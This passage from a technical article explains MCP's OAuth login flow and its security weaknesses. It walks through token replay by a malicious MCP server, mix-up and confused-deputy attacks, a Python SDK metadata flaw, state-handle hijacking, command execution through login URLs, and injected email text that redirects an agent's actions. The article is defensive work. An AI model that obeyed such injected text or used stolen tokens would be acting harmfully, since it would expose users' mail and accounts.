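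Operators can also enforce limits on outgoing connections (egress limits) outside the program, commonly by routing all requests through a proxy that refuses internal destinations. The limits apply even if a developer forgets a check in one tool, as happened at JPMorgan. They could also have helped Airbyte, whose second weakness was that a public tool for building connectors could reach the company's internal network. Some companies run MCP servers and login services at internal addresses and need exceptions for them.

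### What a thief can do with a stolen token

A thief can usually use a stolen token from another computer unless it is tied to a cryptographic key, and the service treats the thief's requests as the legitimate user's. The service checked the password and any second factor when it issued the token, so the thief doesn't need either. David makes this point about Mittwald, where two-factor authentication would have protected a customer's login but not a token the attacker had already copied.

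The token's permissions limit what a thief can do, but at Mittwald each token carried all of the customer's rights in mStudio. KIberblick advises customers of other companies to check whether they can restrict such tokens to individual projects or read-only access.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. At Airbyte, the attacker first accessed credentials at 6:20 p.m. on November 16. The company escalated the problem to a security incident at 10:36 p.m. and completed its shutdown at 4:45 a.m. A token that expired after an hour would have stopped working more than three hours before the escalation. Airbyte had stored long-lived credentials for its customers' other services, and Tricot warned that any stolen ones would work until the customer revoked them. The company has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that have narrower permissions.

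Short token lifetimes don't help much while the attacker can still reach the place where the tokens are stored. The Mittwald attacker had about eight days between exploiting the flaw and the server's shutdown, and could have collected new tokens as old ones expired. Many OAuth clients also store a refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens. A thief who takes the refresh token too may keep access long after the stolen access token expires.

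Revoking a token is faster than waiting for it to expire, but it doesn't always take effect immediately. Some services check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the authorization server that issued it, so they may continue to accept a revoked token until it expires.

A thief can also use a short-lived token, if it permits this, to add an API key or user account that still works after the token expires. Mittwald therefore told customers to change their passwords and check their projects for unfamiliar keys and SSH users. It also advised them to replace any credentials for outside services stored there.

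One stolen secret can lead to many others. LiteLLM is a program that passes requests from applications to language models. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers used a leaked, unrevoked master key to steal GitHub tokens. They then published a malicious release on PyPI, a public collection of Python packages. The release stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

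## How does MCP's login flow tie a token to one server and one user?

How much damage a stolen bearer token can do depends largely on where it works and what it allows. MCP's login flow is meant to tie each token to one user, one server and a short list of permissions. The July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* cover servers reached over HTTP, and login is optional even for those.

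### From a refused request to the login page

Suppose the user from the earlier example has just added her mail provider's hosted server to her assistant. The client has no token and has never contacted this server, so it sends its first request without one. The server refuses:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mail.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
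  scope="mail:read"
```

Status 401 tells the client to log in. The `scope` field lists the permission it needs, and `resource_metadata` gives the address of a document that describes the server. If the server omits that address, the client looks for the document in two standard places on the same site. The document looks like this:

```json
{
  "resource": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
  "authorization_servers": ["https://login.example.com"]
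}
```

According to the API company Zuplo, the client must not use the document unless its `resource` value is identical to the address the client contacted. The second field names the authorization server, which here belongs to the mail provider. A server may list several authorization servers, and the client then chooses one.

The client next fetches a document from the authorization server. It lists the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens, and the security features the server supports. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer named in this document to exactly match the address the client started from. A document from `attacker.example` that names `honest.example` as its issuer fails this check.

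### How the client identifies itself

The authorization server has to know which application is asking for access. Developers traditionally register an application in advance and receive a client ID for it. But in MCP any assistant may connect to any server, and Model Context Protocol calls it impossible to register every client with every authorization server.

The protocol now recommends client ID metadata documents for clients and servers with no prior relationship. The client's ID is a web address, and the developer publishes a description of the application there:

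```json
{
  "client_id": "https://deskassistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "DeskAssistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"],
  "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"
}
```

The authorization server fetches this document during the login. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the server to check that the `client_id` exactly matches the document's address and that `redirect_uris` includes the address where the client wants the user's browser sent after the login. The document's last line means that the client has no secret of its own, which is normal for a desktop program because anyone with a copy could extract the secret.

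Only someone who controls `deskassistant.example` can publish a document there, so the authorization server has some reason to believe the name. It can also restrict access to domains it trusts. In the older method, dynamic client registration, each client sends a description of itself and receives a new ID. The authorization server must keep a record of every client that registers, and an attacker can flood it with registrations. The identity company Auth0 points out that metadata documents remove that risk because there is no registration service to flood.

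A client that already has an ID for the authorization server should use it. Otherwise, it should use a metadata document if the authorization server supports that. If not, it should try dynamic registration, and finally ask the user to enter an ID by hand.

### The login request and PKCE

The client now opens the user's browser at the authorization server with a request like this one, split over several lines for readability. In the request, `%3A` stands for a colon and `%2F` for a slash.

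```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fdeskassistant.example%2Foauth%2Fclient.json
  &redirect_uri=http%3A%2F%2F127.0.0.1%3A3000%2Fcallback
  &scope=mail%3Aread
  &state=k8Vq2nX4
  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmail.example.com%2Fmcp
Host: login.example.com
```

The user enters her password on the mail provider's own page, so neither the assistant nor the MCP server receives it. A consent page then shows the application's name and the permission it requests. If she approves, the authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with a short code. The client checks that the `state` value is the one it sent and that the response comes from the authorization server it chose (the next section explains the second check). It then exchanges the code for a token.

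The code travels through the browser, where another program might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes an intercepted code useless by itself. Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random string called the verifier and computes a hash of it, called the challenge:

```text
verifier  = dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))
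          = E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
```

These values come from RFC 7636, which defines PKCE. SHA-256 is the hash function, and BASE64URL writes its output in characters that are safe in a web address. The client includes only the challenge in the browser request. When it exchanges the code, it sends the verifier directly to the authorization server, which hashes it and compares the result with the stored challenge. An attacker who has seen the code and the challenge still can't work out the verifier.

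MCP's login rules have required PKCE since March 2025. *Authorization Security Considerations* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires clients to use the hashed form, S256, whenever they technically can, rather than the plain form, in which the challenge is the verifier itself. If the authorization server's metadata doesn't list any PKCE methods, the client must abandon the login.

PKCE shows that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the login, but that program may be malicious. Malware on the user's laptop could start a login with DeskAssistant's metadata address as its ID and wait for the code on a local port. It would pass the PKCE check because it created the verifier. The consent page would show DeskAssistant's real name, which Model Context Protocol acknowledges makes the attack hard to detect. The authorization server must display the host name in the redirect address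 and should add a warning when that address is on the user's own machine, but legitimate desktop assistants use such addresses too.

### The resource parameter and the token

The last parameter in the login request, `resource`, comes from the RFC 8707 standard and names the MCP server the client wants a token for. The client must send it in both the browser request and the code exchange, even if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.

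The authorization server should then issue a token that works only at that address. Many access tokens are signed JSON documents, and this one might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
  "client_id": "https://deskassistant.example/oauth/client.json",
  "scope": "mail:read",
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "exp": 1796432400
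}
```

The `sub` (subject) claim identifies the user and `aud` (audience) identifies the server. The last two values, in seconds since 1970, are the times when the token was issued and when it expires, an hour later. Changing any claim invalidates the signature. Other tokens are random strings, so the server typically gets the same information by asking the authorization server.

The client attaches the token to every request it sends to the mail server:

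```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: mail.example.com
Authorization: Bearer <access-token>
```

The mail server has to validate the token on every request, even in the middle of a conversation. It checks the signature, issuer, expiry time, audience and scope, and uses the `sub` claim to decide whose mailbox to search. The model cannot influence that choice because the token never passes through its context. The client must not put the token in a web address, because the address could easily end up in a log.

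Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens. They must also replace a desktop client's refresh token each time the client uses it.

### A replayed token, without and with the audience check

Suppose the user also connects to the hosted currency converter, whose operator is malicious and wants to read her mail. The attack begins with an ordinary login:

1. The converter answers the client's first request with a 401 that asks for the scope `mail:read`.
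2. Its metadata gives its own address, `https://convert.example.net/mcp`, as the resource, but names the mail provider's `login.example.com` as its authorization server.
3. The client opens the mail provider's genuine login page. The user sees that DeskAssistant wants to read her mail, which she has approved before, and approves it again.
4. The client receives a token and sends it to the converter with its next request.
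5. The converter's operator copies the token and sends it to the mail server with a request for her messages.

The client has followed the rules. It may send a server only tokens from that server's own authorization server, but the converter was free to name the mail provider's. What happens next depends on which checks the mail server makes:

| Check | Replayed token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did `login.example.com` sign it? | Yes | Pass |
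| Is it still valid? | Yes, for up to an hour | Pass |
| Does it include `mail:read`? | Yes | Pass |
| Is its audience `https://mail.example.com/mcp`? | No, the audience is `https://convert.example.net/mcp` | Fail |

If the mail server makes only the first three checks, it returns the user's messages. If it also checks the audience, it responds with a 401, and the operator can use the token only at the converter, which he already controls.

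A similar attack led to the rule in 2025. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* describes a user who copies the address of a hotel-booking server from a blog post and doesn't notice that the "l" in "travel" is a capital "I". The fake server copies the real one's metadata and waits for the client to send it a token. With the `resource` parameter, the authorization server can show the user the address she is authorizing and refuse to issue tokens for servers it doesn't recognize. The fake server can't change the parameter, because the client computes it from the address it is connecting to.

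The audience check also limits the damage a compromised server can do when a company's servers all rely on one login service. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes how, without this check, the server could replay its users' tokens at every other server that trusts the same service.

This protection depends on the authorization server, which might ignore the `resource` parameter and give every token the mail service as a fixed audience. The converter's token would then pass all four checks. The den.dev post called the parameter a "best-effort" mitigation for this reason, and under the July 2026 rules it still binds tokens only where the authorization server supports it. The identity company WorkOS (2026) reported in September that many implementations still omit both the parameter and the audience check.

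### Why servers must not pass tokens on

Many MCP servers are a thin layer over an older service. Suppose the mail server gets its data from the provider's mail API, a separate interface for programs. The specification forbids the server from forwarding the user's token to that API, a practice called token passthrough, even though this would be the easiest way to build the server.

The API should reject the forwarded token, because the token's audience is the MCP server. To make passthrough work, developers have to weaken the audience check in one of two places. If the API stops checking audiences, it will also accept tokens meant for the currency converter or any other server that uses the same login service. If the client instead gets a token for the API, the MCP server has to accept a token that wasn't issued for it. A thief who stole an API token from an unrelated application could then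 use it through the MCP server.

Passthrough also makes attacks harder to investigate. Model Context Protocol warns that a service further down the chain may wrongly rely on the MCP server having validated the token. That service's logs may attribute the request to the wrong source, and the MCP server may not be able to tell its clients apart if it can't read their tokens. Per-client rate limits can fail for the same reason.

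The server must instead use two tokens:

```text
client      -- token A, audience: MCP server -->  MCP server
MCP server  -- token B, audience: mail API   -->  mail API
```

The MCP server validates token A and identifies the user from it. To call the API, the server acts as an OAuth client and uses a separate token, B, from the API's authorization server. It never forwards token A or gives token B to the client, so each service can reject any token that wasn't issued for it.

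This arrangement may require the server to store a token B for every user, and the previous section showed what happens when attackers reach such a store. The API also depends on the MCP server to choose the right token. If a bug made the server use another user's token B, the API would accept the request as valid and return the wrong person's mail.

### Narrow scopes and requests for more

A token's scopes determine what the client can do at the one server that accepts it. The user's token has only `mail:read`, which is enough to find an invoice. If she then asks the assistant to reply to the print shop, the server refuses the call:

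```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="mail:send",
  resource_metadata="https://mail.example.com/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp"
```

Status 403 means the token is valid but doesn't permit this action. The client can ask for more permission, which is called step-up authorization. It combines the scopes it has already requested with the new one, opens the browser again and requests a token for `mail:read` and `mail:send`. If the user approves, the client retries the call. It should give up after a few failures.

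Without the old scope, the new token could send mail but not search it. The next search would trigger another login, and the client could keep switching between the two scopes. The November 2025 version recommended that servers include the old scopes in their refusals. Since July 2026 the client has had to keep track of them, so the server doesn't need to store each client's scopes.

Narrow scopes help against action redirection as well as theft. If a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward the mailbox but the token is read-only, the mail server refuses and the user sees an unexpected request for permission to send mail, which is a fairly clear warning. But once she has approved `mail:send` for a genuine reply, the same attack no longer triggers a request. The client adds new scopes to the old ones, so its token tends to become more powerful over time.

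A client first requests the scopes specified in the server's 401 response or, if there are none, every scope in the server's metadata. The metadata should list only the scopes needed for basic use. Model Context Protocol's list of common mistakes includes publishing every possible scope, using catch-all scopes such as `full-access`, and bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts. Servers do have a reason to bundle some related scopes, because frequent requests lead to approval fatigue.

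Scopes are also coarse, so `mail:send` covers both a reply to the print shop and a message to an attacker. Dissanayaka describes step-up as an OAuth flow built for humans to click through, applied to an autonomous caller. OAuth can confirm that the user granted a permission but, as Dissanayaka points out, not whether the agent should have sought it.

### State handles after the end of sessions

Some tasks take several calls. To send a message with an attachment, the assistant might create a draft, add a file and then send it, and the server has to link all three calls to the same draft. Before July 2026, an MCP server could do this with a session ID. The client's software returned the ID in a header with every request, without passing it to the model.

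*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed replacing these sessions with state handles, which are identifiers that the model carries from call to call, such as `draft_7f3a` for a draft. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), handles are often more powerful than hidden sessions because the model can use a handle from one tool with another.

But handles can leak through saved conversations. Backslash Security points out that they have no built-in link to a user, so each developer has to write a check that the handle belongs to the logged-in user. Without that check, an attacker who has copied a handle can log in with their own account and open someone else's draft, an attack called state-handle hijacking.

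The audience check doesn't prevent it, because the attacker has a valid token for the right server. To tie a handle to its user, the security rules suggest storing each item under a combination of the user's ID and the handle, and taking the ID from the verified token:

| Caller's verified ID | Handle in the call | Key the server looks up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `user-4821` | `draft_7f3a` | `user-4821:draft_7f3a` | The draft |
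| `user-9050` | `draft_7f3a` | `user-9050:draft_7f3a` | Nothing |

The server must not take the user's ID from the tool's arguments, because an attacker could supply someone else's. It has to look up the ID on every call, because there is no longer a session that would keep an earlier check valid.

Real handles should also be much longer and random. A reference design from the Agentic AI Foundation uses 128 random bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> values, far too many to guess. Randomness doesn't protect a handle that leaks, so the server still needs the lookup. An expiry time limits how long a leaked handle is useful.

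A server without login has no verified user to tie a handle to, so anyone who has the handle can use it. Even with login, the lookup can't stop a user's own agent from misusing a handle when it follows injected text, because the agent's calls carry the user's token.

### How the login rules developed

The specification has had five releases, and every one since the first has changed the login rules:

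| Revision | Change to login | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No login rules | None (local servers could take keys from the user's machine) |
| March 2025 | First OAuth rules, with PKCE required and dynamic client registration recommended | Remote servers had no standard way to log users in |
| June 2025 | Separate role for the authorization server; `resource` parameter required | Servers had to handle logins themselves, and a malicious server could obtain tokens that worked elsewhere |
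| November 2025 | Client ID metadata documents recommended; clients can request scopes as needed | Clients and authorization servers had no prior relationship, and clients requested too much permission at the start |
| July 2026 | Issuer check on login responses; stored client credentials tied to one authorization server; dynamic client registration deprecated | A client could send a code or credential to the wrong authorization server, and dynamic registration scaled poorly |

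The March 2025 rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), allowed a separate authorization server, but their main example had the MCP server log users in and issue tokens itself. If a server published no metadata, the client had to assume the login page was at `/authorize` on the same site. Anyone who wanted to offer a few tools could therefore end up running a login service. The rules required servers to validate tokens but didn't yet include the `resource` parameter.

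The June revision separated the two jobs. MCP servers were no longer responsible for issuing tokens or authenticating users, according to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist who worked on the change. An MCP server could now rely on a login service that a company already ran. The change also made a token's audience more important, because many servers could share one authorization server, and a token without an audience might work at all of them.

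Client registration took longer to settle. The March 2025 rules called dynamic registration "crucial" because clients can't know every server in advance. Metadata documents meet the same need without a registration step, and they became the recommended method in November 2025. Dynamic registration still works for older authorization servers. Its removal is planned for a future version of the protocol and, as with sampling, can't happen before July 28, 2027.

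## How can a malicious server attack the login itself?

The audience check protects a token after the authorization server has issued it. A malicious MCP server can attack earlier, during the login, because the client gets the login address from that same server.

This weakness is part of MCP's design. When an ordinary website offers a "log in with Google" button, its developer has entered Google's login address in advance. An MCP client may connect to a server its developer has never heard of, so it has to follow the server's directions. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that one client deals with many MCP servers, each of which may use a different authorization server. The client therefore has to know which authorization server is responsible for each MCP server and which one sent a given response. A client that confuses two authorization servers can send a code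 or secret from one to the other.

### The mix-up attack

In a mix-up attack, a hostile authorization server gets the client to hand over a code that an honest one issued. Suppose the currency converter's operator runs his own authorization server at `login.convert.example.net`. The user has just added the converter to her assistant:

1. The converter's metadata names the operator's authorization server. The client fetches that server's metadata, which is entirely valid.
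2. The client opens the user's browser there, with the usual `state` value and PKCE challenge.
3. The hostile server redirects the browser to the mail provider's genuine login page. It copies the `state` value, the challenge and the client's redirect address, but asks for access to the user's mail.
4. The user logs in and approves. The mail provider sends the client a code.
5. The client recognizes the `state` value and assumes that the code came from the hostile server. It sends the code there, along with the PKCE verifier.
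6. The operator redeems the code at the mail provider and receives a token for the user's mail.

The user might wonder why a currency converter needs access to her email, but the login page is real and shows the name of an assistant she uses every day.

The protections in the previous section don't stop this attack. PKCE fails because the client gives the attacker the verifier. The audience check fails too, because the hostile server writes the request in step 3 and can put the mail server's address in the `resource` parameter, so the stolen token has the right audience.

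Client ID metadata documents make step 3 slightly easier because the attacker doesn't have to find out which ID the client has at the mail provider. Model Context Protocol describes these IDs as portable, meaning a client uses the same one everywhere.

### What the issuer check compares

RFC 9207, an OAuth standard from 2022, adds the authorization server's identity to the response that carries the code. The mail provider's response in step 4 would look like this, split over several lines:

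```http
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback
  ?code=<authorization-code>
  &state=k8Vq2nX4
  &iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.example.com
```

The `iss` (issuer) value is the address that identifies the authorization server. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol has required clients to record the expected issuer before opening the browser and to compare it with any `iss` value in the response. Here the client expected `https://login.convert.example.net` but received `https://login.example.com`, so it must stop before sending the code anywhere.

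The two strings must match exactly, so even an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch. The rule also covers error responses. If the issuer is wrong, the client must not show the user the error message.

Some authorization servers don't send an issuer. What the client does then depends on whether the authorization server's metadata says that it will:

| Metadata promises an issuer | Response contains an issuer | What the client does |
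|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Continues |

The last row leaves a gap. In a mix-up attack, the client believes it is logging in at the hostile server, so it consults that server's metadata. The operator can leave out the promise. The client will then notice the attack only if the mail provider includes its issuer in the response, which the specification recommends but does not require.

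Lauber (2026) explains in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, the proposal behind the rule, that many existing servers would not have met a stricter requirement. According to the specification, a future version is expected to make the issuer mandatory.

In another OAuth defence against mix-ups, the client uses a different redirect address for each authorization server. Lauber rejected this defence for MCP because a client's metadata document is a fixed file, so it can't list an address for every authorization server the client might meet.

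The issuer check also depends on the client's software. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* (2026) found that this version of the official Python library, which followed the November 2025 rules, did not validate the issuer. In the TypeScript library, the host's own code passes the response to the library. Model Context Protocol recommends passing the whole response, because a developer who passes the values separately can leave out the issuer. The library rejects a call without an issuer only if the metadata indicated that the response would include one.

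### The Python library flaw

The issuer check is useless if the client recorded the wrong issuer to begin with. An attacker could arrange that by publishing metadata that claims to belong to someone else:

| Field in the attacker's metadata | Whose address it contains | What the client uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| `issuer` | The mail provider's | To recognize the response |
| `authorization_endpoint` | The mail provider's | To open the login page |
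| `token_endpoint` | The attacker's | To exchange the code for a token |

The user would log in on the genuine page, and the response would contain the issuer the client expected. The client would then send the code to the attacker. To prevent this, the Model Context Protocol requires the issuer to match the address, as described in the previous section.

Affected versions of the Python library didn't always make this check. In September 2026 the library's maintainers published an advisory on the flaw, which the security firm Cycode had reported. According to The Hacker News, a malicious MCP server could either name the attacker's own login service or supply false details for the real one. In both cases the client sent the attacker the authorization code, the PKCE verifier and the client secret, which is the application's own password at the login service.

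PKCE gave no protection, because a client always sends the verifier to the token endpoint along with the code. Cycode completed the whole exchange in a test and says the resulting token carries whatever permissions the application had.

The flaw affects versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. The fixes, in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, shipped on September 7. Before fetching any details, a fixed client determines which login service they should name. It then rejects details that name a different one.

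An application was at risk if it used the library to connect to remote servers, logged in through one of the library's OAuth components, and might contact a server that the application's owner didn't fully control. The flaw did not affect MCP servers, local connections or clients that obtained their tokens some other way.

In *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass*, Belt describes reporting the weakness to Anthropic's disclosure programme, which confirmed the analysis but closed the report as a duplicate. That programme stopped covering MCP's code on February 19, 2026, so Anthropic had probably known about the problem for more than six months before the fix. Belt had also suggested requiring all the addresses in the metadata to be on the issuer's own site. That would block the mixed addresses in the table, but some legitimate login services might spread their addresses over several sites.

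### Why two components need more than an upgrade

Some MCP clients, such as a program that compiles a report every night, run without a person. They send their ID and secret directly to the authorization server and receive a token. The library has two components for this, called providers. `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` sends a secret, and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` sends a signed statement instead.

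These clients were easier to attack because nobody had to approve a login. The advisory rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for them and 6.5 for clients that log in a user. The issuer check from RFC 9207 can't protect these clients because there is no response from a login page to check.

Upgrading alone doesn't protect these two providers. The developer gives the program a client ID and secret, but the library can't determine which authorization server issued them. If a malicious MCP server names the attacker's login service, and that service truthfully identifies itself, its metadata passes the new check and the client sends the secret to the attacker.

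The developer has to name the right authorization server in the last line of the setup:

```python
provider = ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider(
    server_url="https://mail.example.com/mcp",
    storage=token_storage,
    client_id="nightly-report",
    client_secret=secret,
    issuer="https://login.example.com",
)
```

With that line, the client stops if the MCP server directs it to a different authorization server. Without it, the library uses whichever authorization server it discovers, according to Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*. The line will become mandatory in version 3.0. Until then, the library only issues a warning when the line is missing, and developers using version 1.30.0 may never see it because Python hides that type of warning by default. An older provider, `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider`, has no such setting, so developers have to replace it.

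A signed statement is probably safer than a secret, because it normally names the one authorization server that should accept it. If the client addresses a statement to the attacker's server, the real server should reject it. That protection disappears if the developer supplies a ready-made statement, because the client sends that same statement to any server.

Since July 2026, the specification has required clients to store credentials under the issuer they came from and never use them with another issuer. The Python library's default therefore seems not to meet this requirement. The TypeScript library has a similar setting, which Model Context Protocol's *Authenticate without a user* mentions as a tip. In both libraries, existing programs keep working after an upgrade but stay exposed unless a developer reads the documentation.

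Developers who have upgraded the Python library should also delete any client registrations it stored before the upgrade, because those are not linked to an issuer. If a client may have contacted a malicious server, its owner needs to replace its secret and revoke its tokens. According to Model Context Protocol, anyone who steals a client secret can log in as the application until someone replaces the secret.

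A client that has chosen the right address can still leak a secret if it follows a redirect to another site. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes such a flaw in the TypeScript library. With certain redirects, the client sent the new site its whole request body, which could include a refresh token and a client secret. The maintainers published the fix in October 2026. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists a similar flaw in the Python library.

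### How a remembered approval helps an attacker

An honest MCP server can also weaken the login in a way that helps a malicious client. MCP's documents call this attack the confused deputy problem.

Suppose a company runs an MCP server that gives assistants access to a calendar service. The calendar's login service doesn't let unknown clients register themselves, so the company has registered its server by hand under a single ID, `calendar-proxy`. Assistants log in to the company's server, which acts as a proxy by logging in to the calendar on their behalf. Every assistant therefore looks like the same client to the calendar service.

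Model Context Protocol describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. The user connects her own assistant and approves `calendar-proxy` on the calendar's consent page. The calendar service stores a cookie in her browser to remember her approval.
2. The attacker registers his own client with the proxy and gives a redirect address on his own website.
3. He sends the user a link that starts a login for his client. She clicks it.
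4. The proxy sends her browser to the calendar service, again as `calendar-proxy`.
5. The calendar service finds the cookie, skips the consent page and returns a code to the proxy.
6. The proxy exchanges this code for a calendar token. It then creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's address.
7. The attacker redeems the proxy's code and can now use the user's calendar through the proxy.

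The user approved the proxy, but nobody asked her to approve the attacker's client. PKCE doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker started the login and has the verifier. The token he receives is meant for the proxy, so it passes the audience check.

The attack works only if the proxy uses a fixed client ID, allows open registration and doesn't ask the user to approve each client, and the calendar service remembers an earlier approval. The proxy's developer usually can't change how the calendar service remembers approvals, but can make the proxy ask the user to approve each client.

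### Consent for each client

The specification requires a proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check it before sending her to the outside service:

| Client that starts the login | On the user's list? | What the proxy does |
|---|---|---|
| The user's assistant | Yes | Sends her to the calendar's login service |
| The attacker's client | No | Shows its own consent page first |

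The attack now stops between steps 3 and 4 unless the user approves the attacker's client. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions it wants and the address that will receive the code. The address is the most useful clue, because dynamic registration lets the attacker give his client any name. If the proxy stores the user's approval in a cookie, the cookie must apply only to the client she approved.

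The proxy also has to check that the person who completes the login is the one who approved the client. FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, didn't make this check. According to the security company Mondoo, an attacker could start a login with his own client, approve it himself and copy the GitHub address the proxy sent him to next. If he then got a victim to open that address, GitHub would skip its consent page if the victim had already approved the proxy.

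To prevent this, the proxy must create a random `state` value for each login and store a matching value in the user's browser only after she approves. When the browser returns, the proxy compares the two. In an attack, the comparison fails because the approval happened in the attacker's browser, so the victim's browser doesn't have the value.

Several real services have had problems of this kind. GitHub's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in FastMCP when developers used it with Microsoft's login service, Entra ID. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* found that MCP servers often mishandled consent or failed to tie a login to the user's browser, so one click on a malicious link could expose an account. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes' *Open OAuth Dynamic Client Registration in MCP Servers* reported related weaknesses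 at a social platform, a payments company and a cloud collaboration service. Salt Labs, which found the weaknesses, did not name the three.

MCP has deprecated dynamic registration, but proxies that still support it remain open to the attack. Metadata documents probably don't remove the danger by themselves, because an attacker can publish one on his own website.

### Login addresses that run code

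The attacks described so far steal a code, a secret or a token. A malicious server may also be able to use the address of the login page to take over the user's computer. The client gets this address from metadata that the server controls, and has to open it in a browser.

Clients have mishandled the login address in two dangerous ways. A client built with web technology may open an address that begins with `javascript:` and run the rest of it as code. Other clients launch the browser by passing the address to a command shell, a program that runs typed commands. The shell can interpret part of the address as another command and run it with the user's permissions.

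The best-known case is CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in `mcp-remote`, a program that connects hosts supporting only local servers to remote ones. The security firm JFrog disclosed in July 2025 that a malicious server could supply a login address that made `mcp-remote` run commands on the user's computer. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

This flaw removed a remote server's main safety advantage over a local one. The attack also happened before the login page appeared, so it didn't require the user to enter a password or approve anything there, and limiting the token's permissions wouldn't have stopped it.

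The specification now requires clients to accept only web addresses for the login page, with unencrypted `http://` allowed only for testing on the user's own machine. It also forbids opening the address through a shell. Clients need both rules because an ordinary web address can contain characters that a shell treats as part of a command. Even so, The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reported another such case in October. OpenCode, a coding agent, let a malicious server run code on Windows computers when a developer started to log in. Its developers have fixed the flaw.

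### Flaws in the specification and in implementations

Some of these problems come from MCP's rules, and others from software that didn't follow them or handled the details badly:

| Problem | Main source | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| The client asks an unfamiliar server where to log in | Specification | This is part of the design, so clients have to check what they receive |
| Mix-up attacks | Specification, which had no issuer check until July 2026 | Authorization servers need to send their issuer |
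| False metadata accepted by the Python library | Implementation | Developers need to upgrade |
| Secrets sent without a named issuer | Implementation | Developers need to upgrade and name the issuer |
| Secrets sent on after a redirect | Implementation | Developers need to upgrade |
| Remembered approval in proxies | Mostly implementation | Each proxy needs consent for each client |
| Login addresses that run code | Implementation | Each client needs to open addresses safely |

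It isn't always clear whether a flaw comes from the specification or its implementation. Lauber notes that the OAuth standards already required clients to check the issuer in metadata before MCP's own rules repeated it, so the Python flaw counts as an implementation error. But Obsidian Security traces the proxy flaws partly to the specification. Under MCP's rules, a server only accepts tokens, whereas many real servers also have to issue them and log in elsewhere.

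A correction to the specification protects users only after developers change their software, and sometimes upgrading isn't enough. Cornelißen reports that three of the five security fixes for the TypeScript library in October 2026 had no effect until developers also changed their own code or settings. One of the three adds the audience check for tokens, which is off by default.

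## How can an agent hold an identity and limited authority of its own?

MCP's login produces a token that identifies a user and a piece of client software. In the earlier example, the token contained `user-4821` and the address of DeskAssistant's metadata document. Every copy of DeskAssistant uses the same address, and so does every agent the user runs in it. If she has one agent sorting invoices and another answering customers, the mail server can't tell which one sent a request or for what task.

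Users are harder to identify at the next step, when the MCP server calls another service. *OAuth in MCP*, a post on the blog tianpan.co, describes a shared service account as the most common arrangement, though it gives no figures. The server uses one key to the outside service for all users. If someone deletes a file through an agent, the outside service's log shows only the shared account. The MCP server must also decide what each user may see, which the outside service would normally do.

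Agents can create the same problem by starting other agents. At a July 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes the OAuth standards, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use their parent's credentials. According to the IETF notes, every request then looks as if the parent had sent it.

### Acting as the user or for the user

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for a program to use someone else's authority. In impersonation, the program's token identifies only the user, so the service that receives it can't tell the program from the user. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the program and the user.

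| Arrangement | What the mail service can record when an agent deletes a message |
|---|---|
| Shared service account | `mail-connector` deleted it |
| Impersonation | `user-4821` deleted it |
| Delegation | `invoice-agent-17` deleted it for `user-4821` |

An authorization server can limit an impersonation token to certain permissions or a short time, so impersonation doesn't have to give an agent full access. But the service can't apply stricter rules to agents than to people if it can't tell which requests come from agents.

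### Exchanging one token for another

Token exchange lets a program trade a token for a different one at the authorization server. Suppose the assistant starts `invoice-agent-17` to find the print shop's invoice, and the user's existing token allows both reading and sending mail. The software around the model makes this request, shown without the usual encoding:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
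Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

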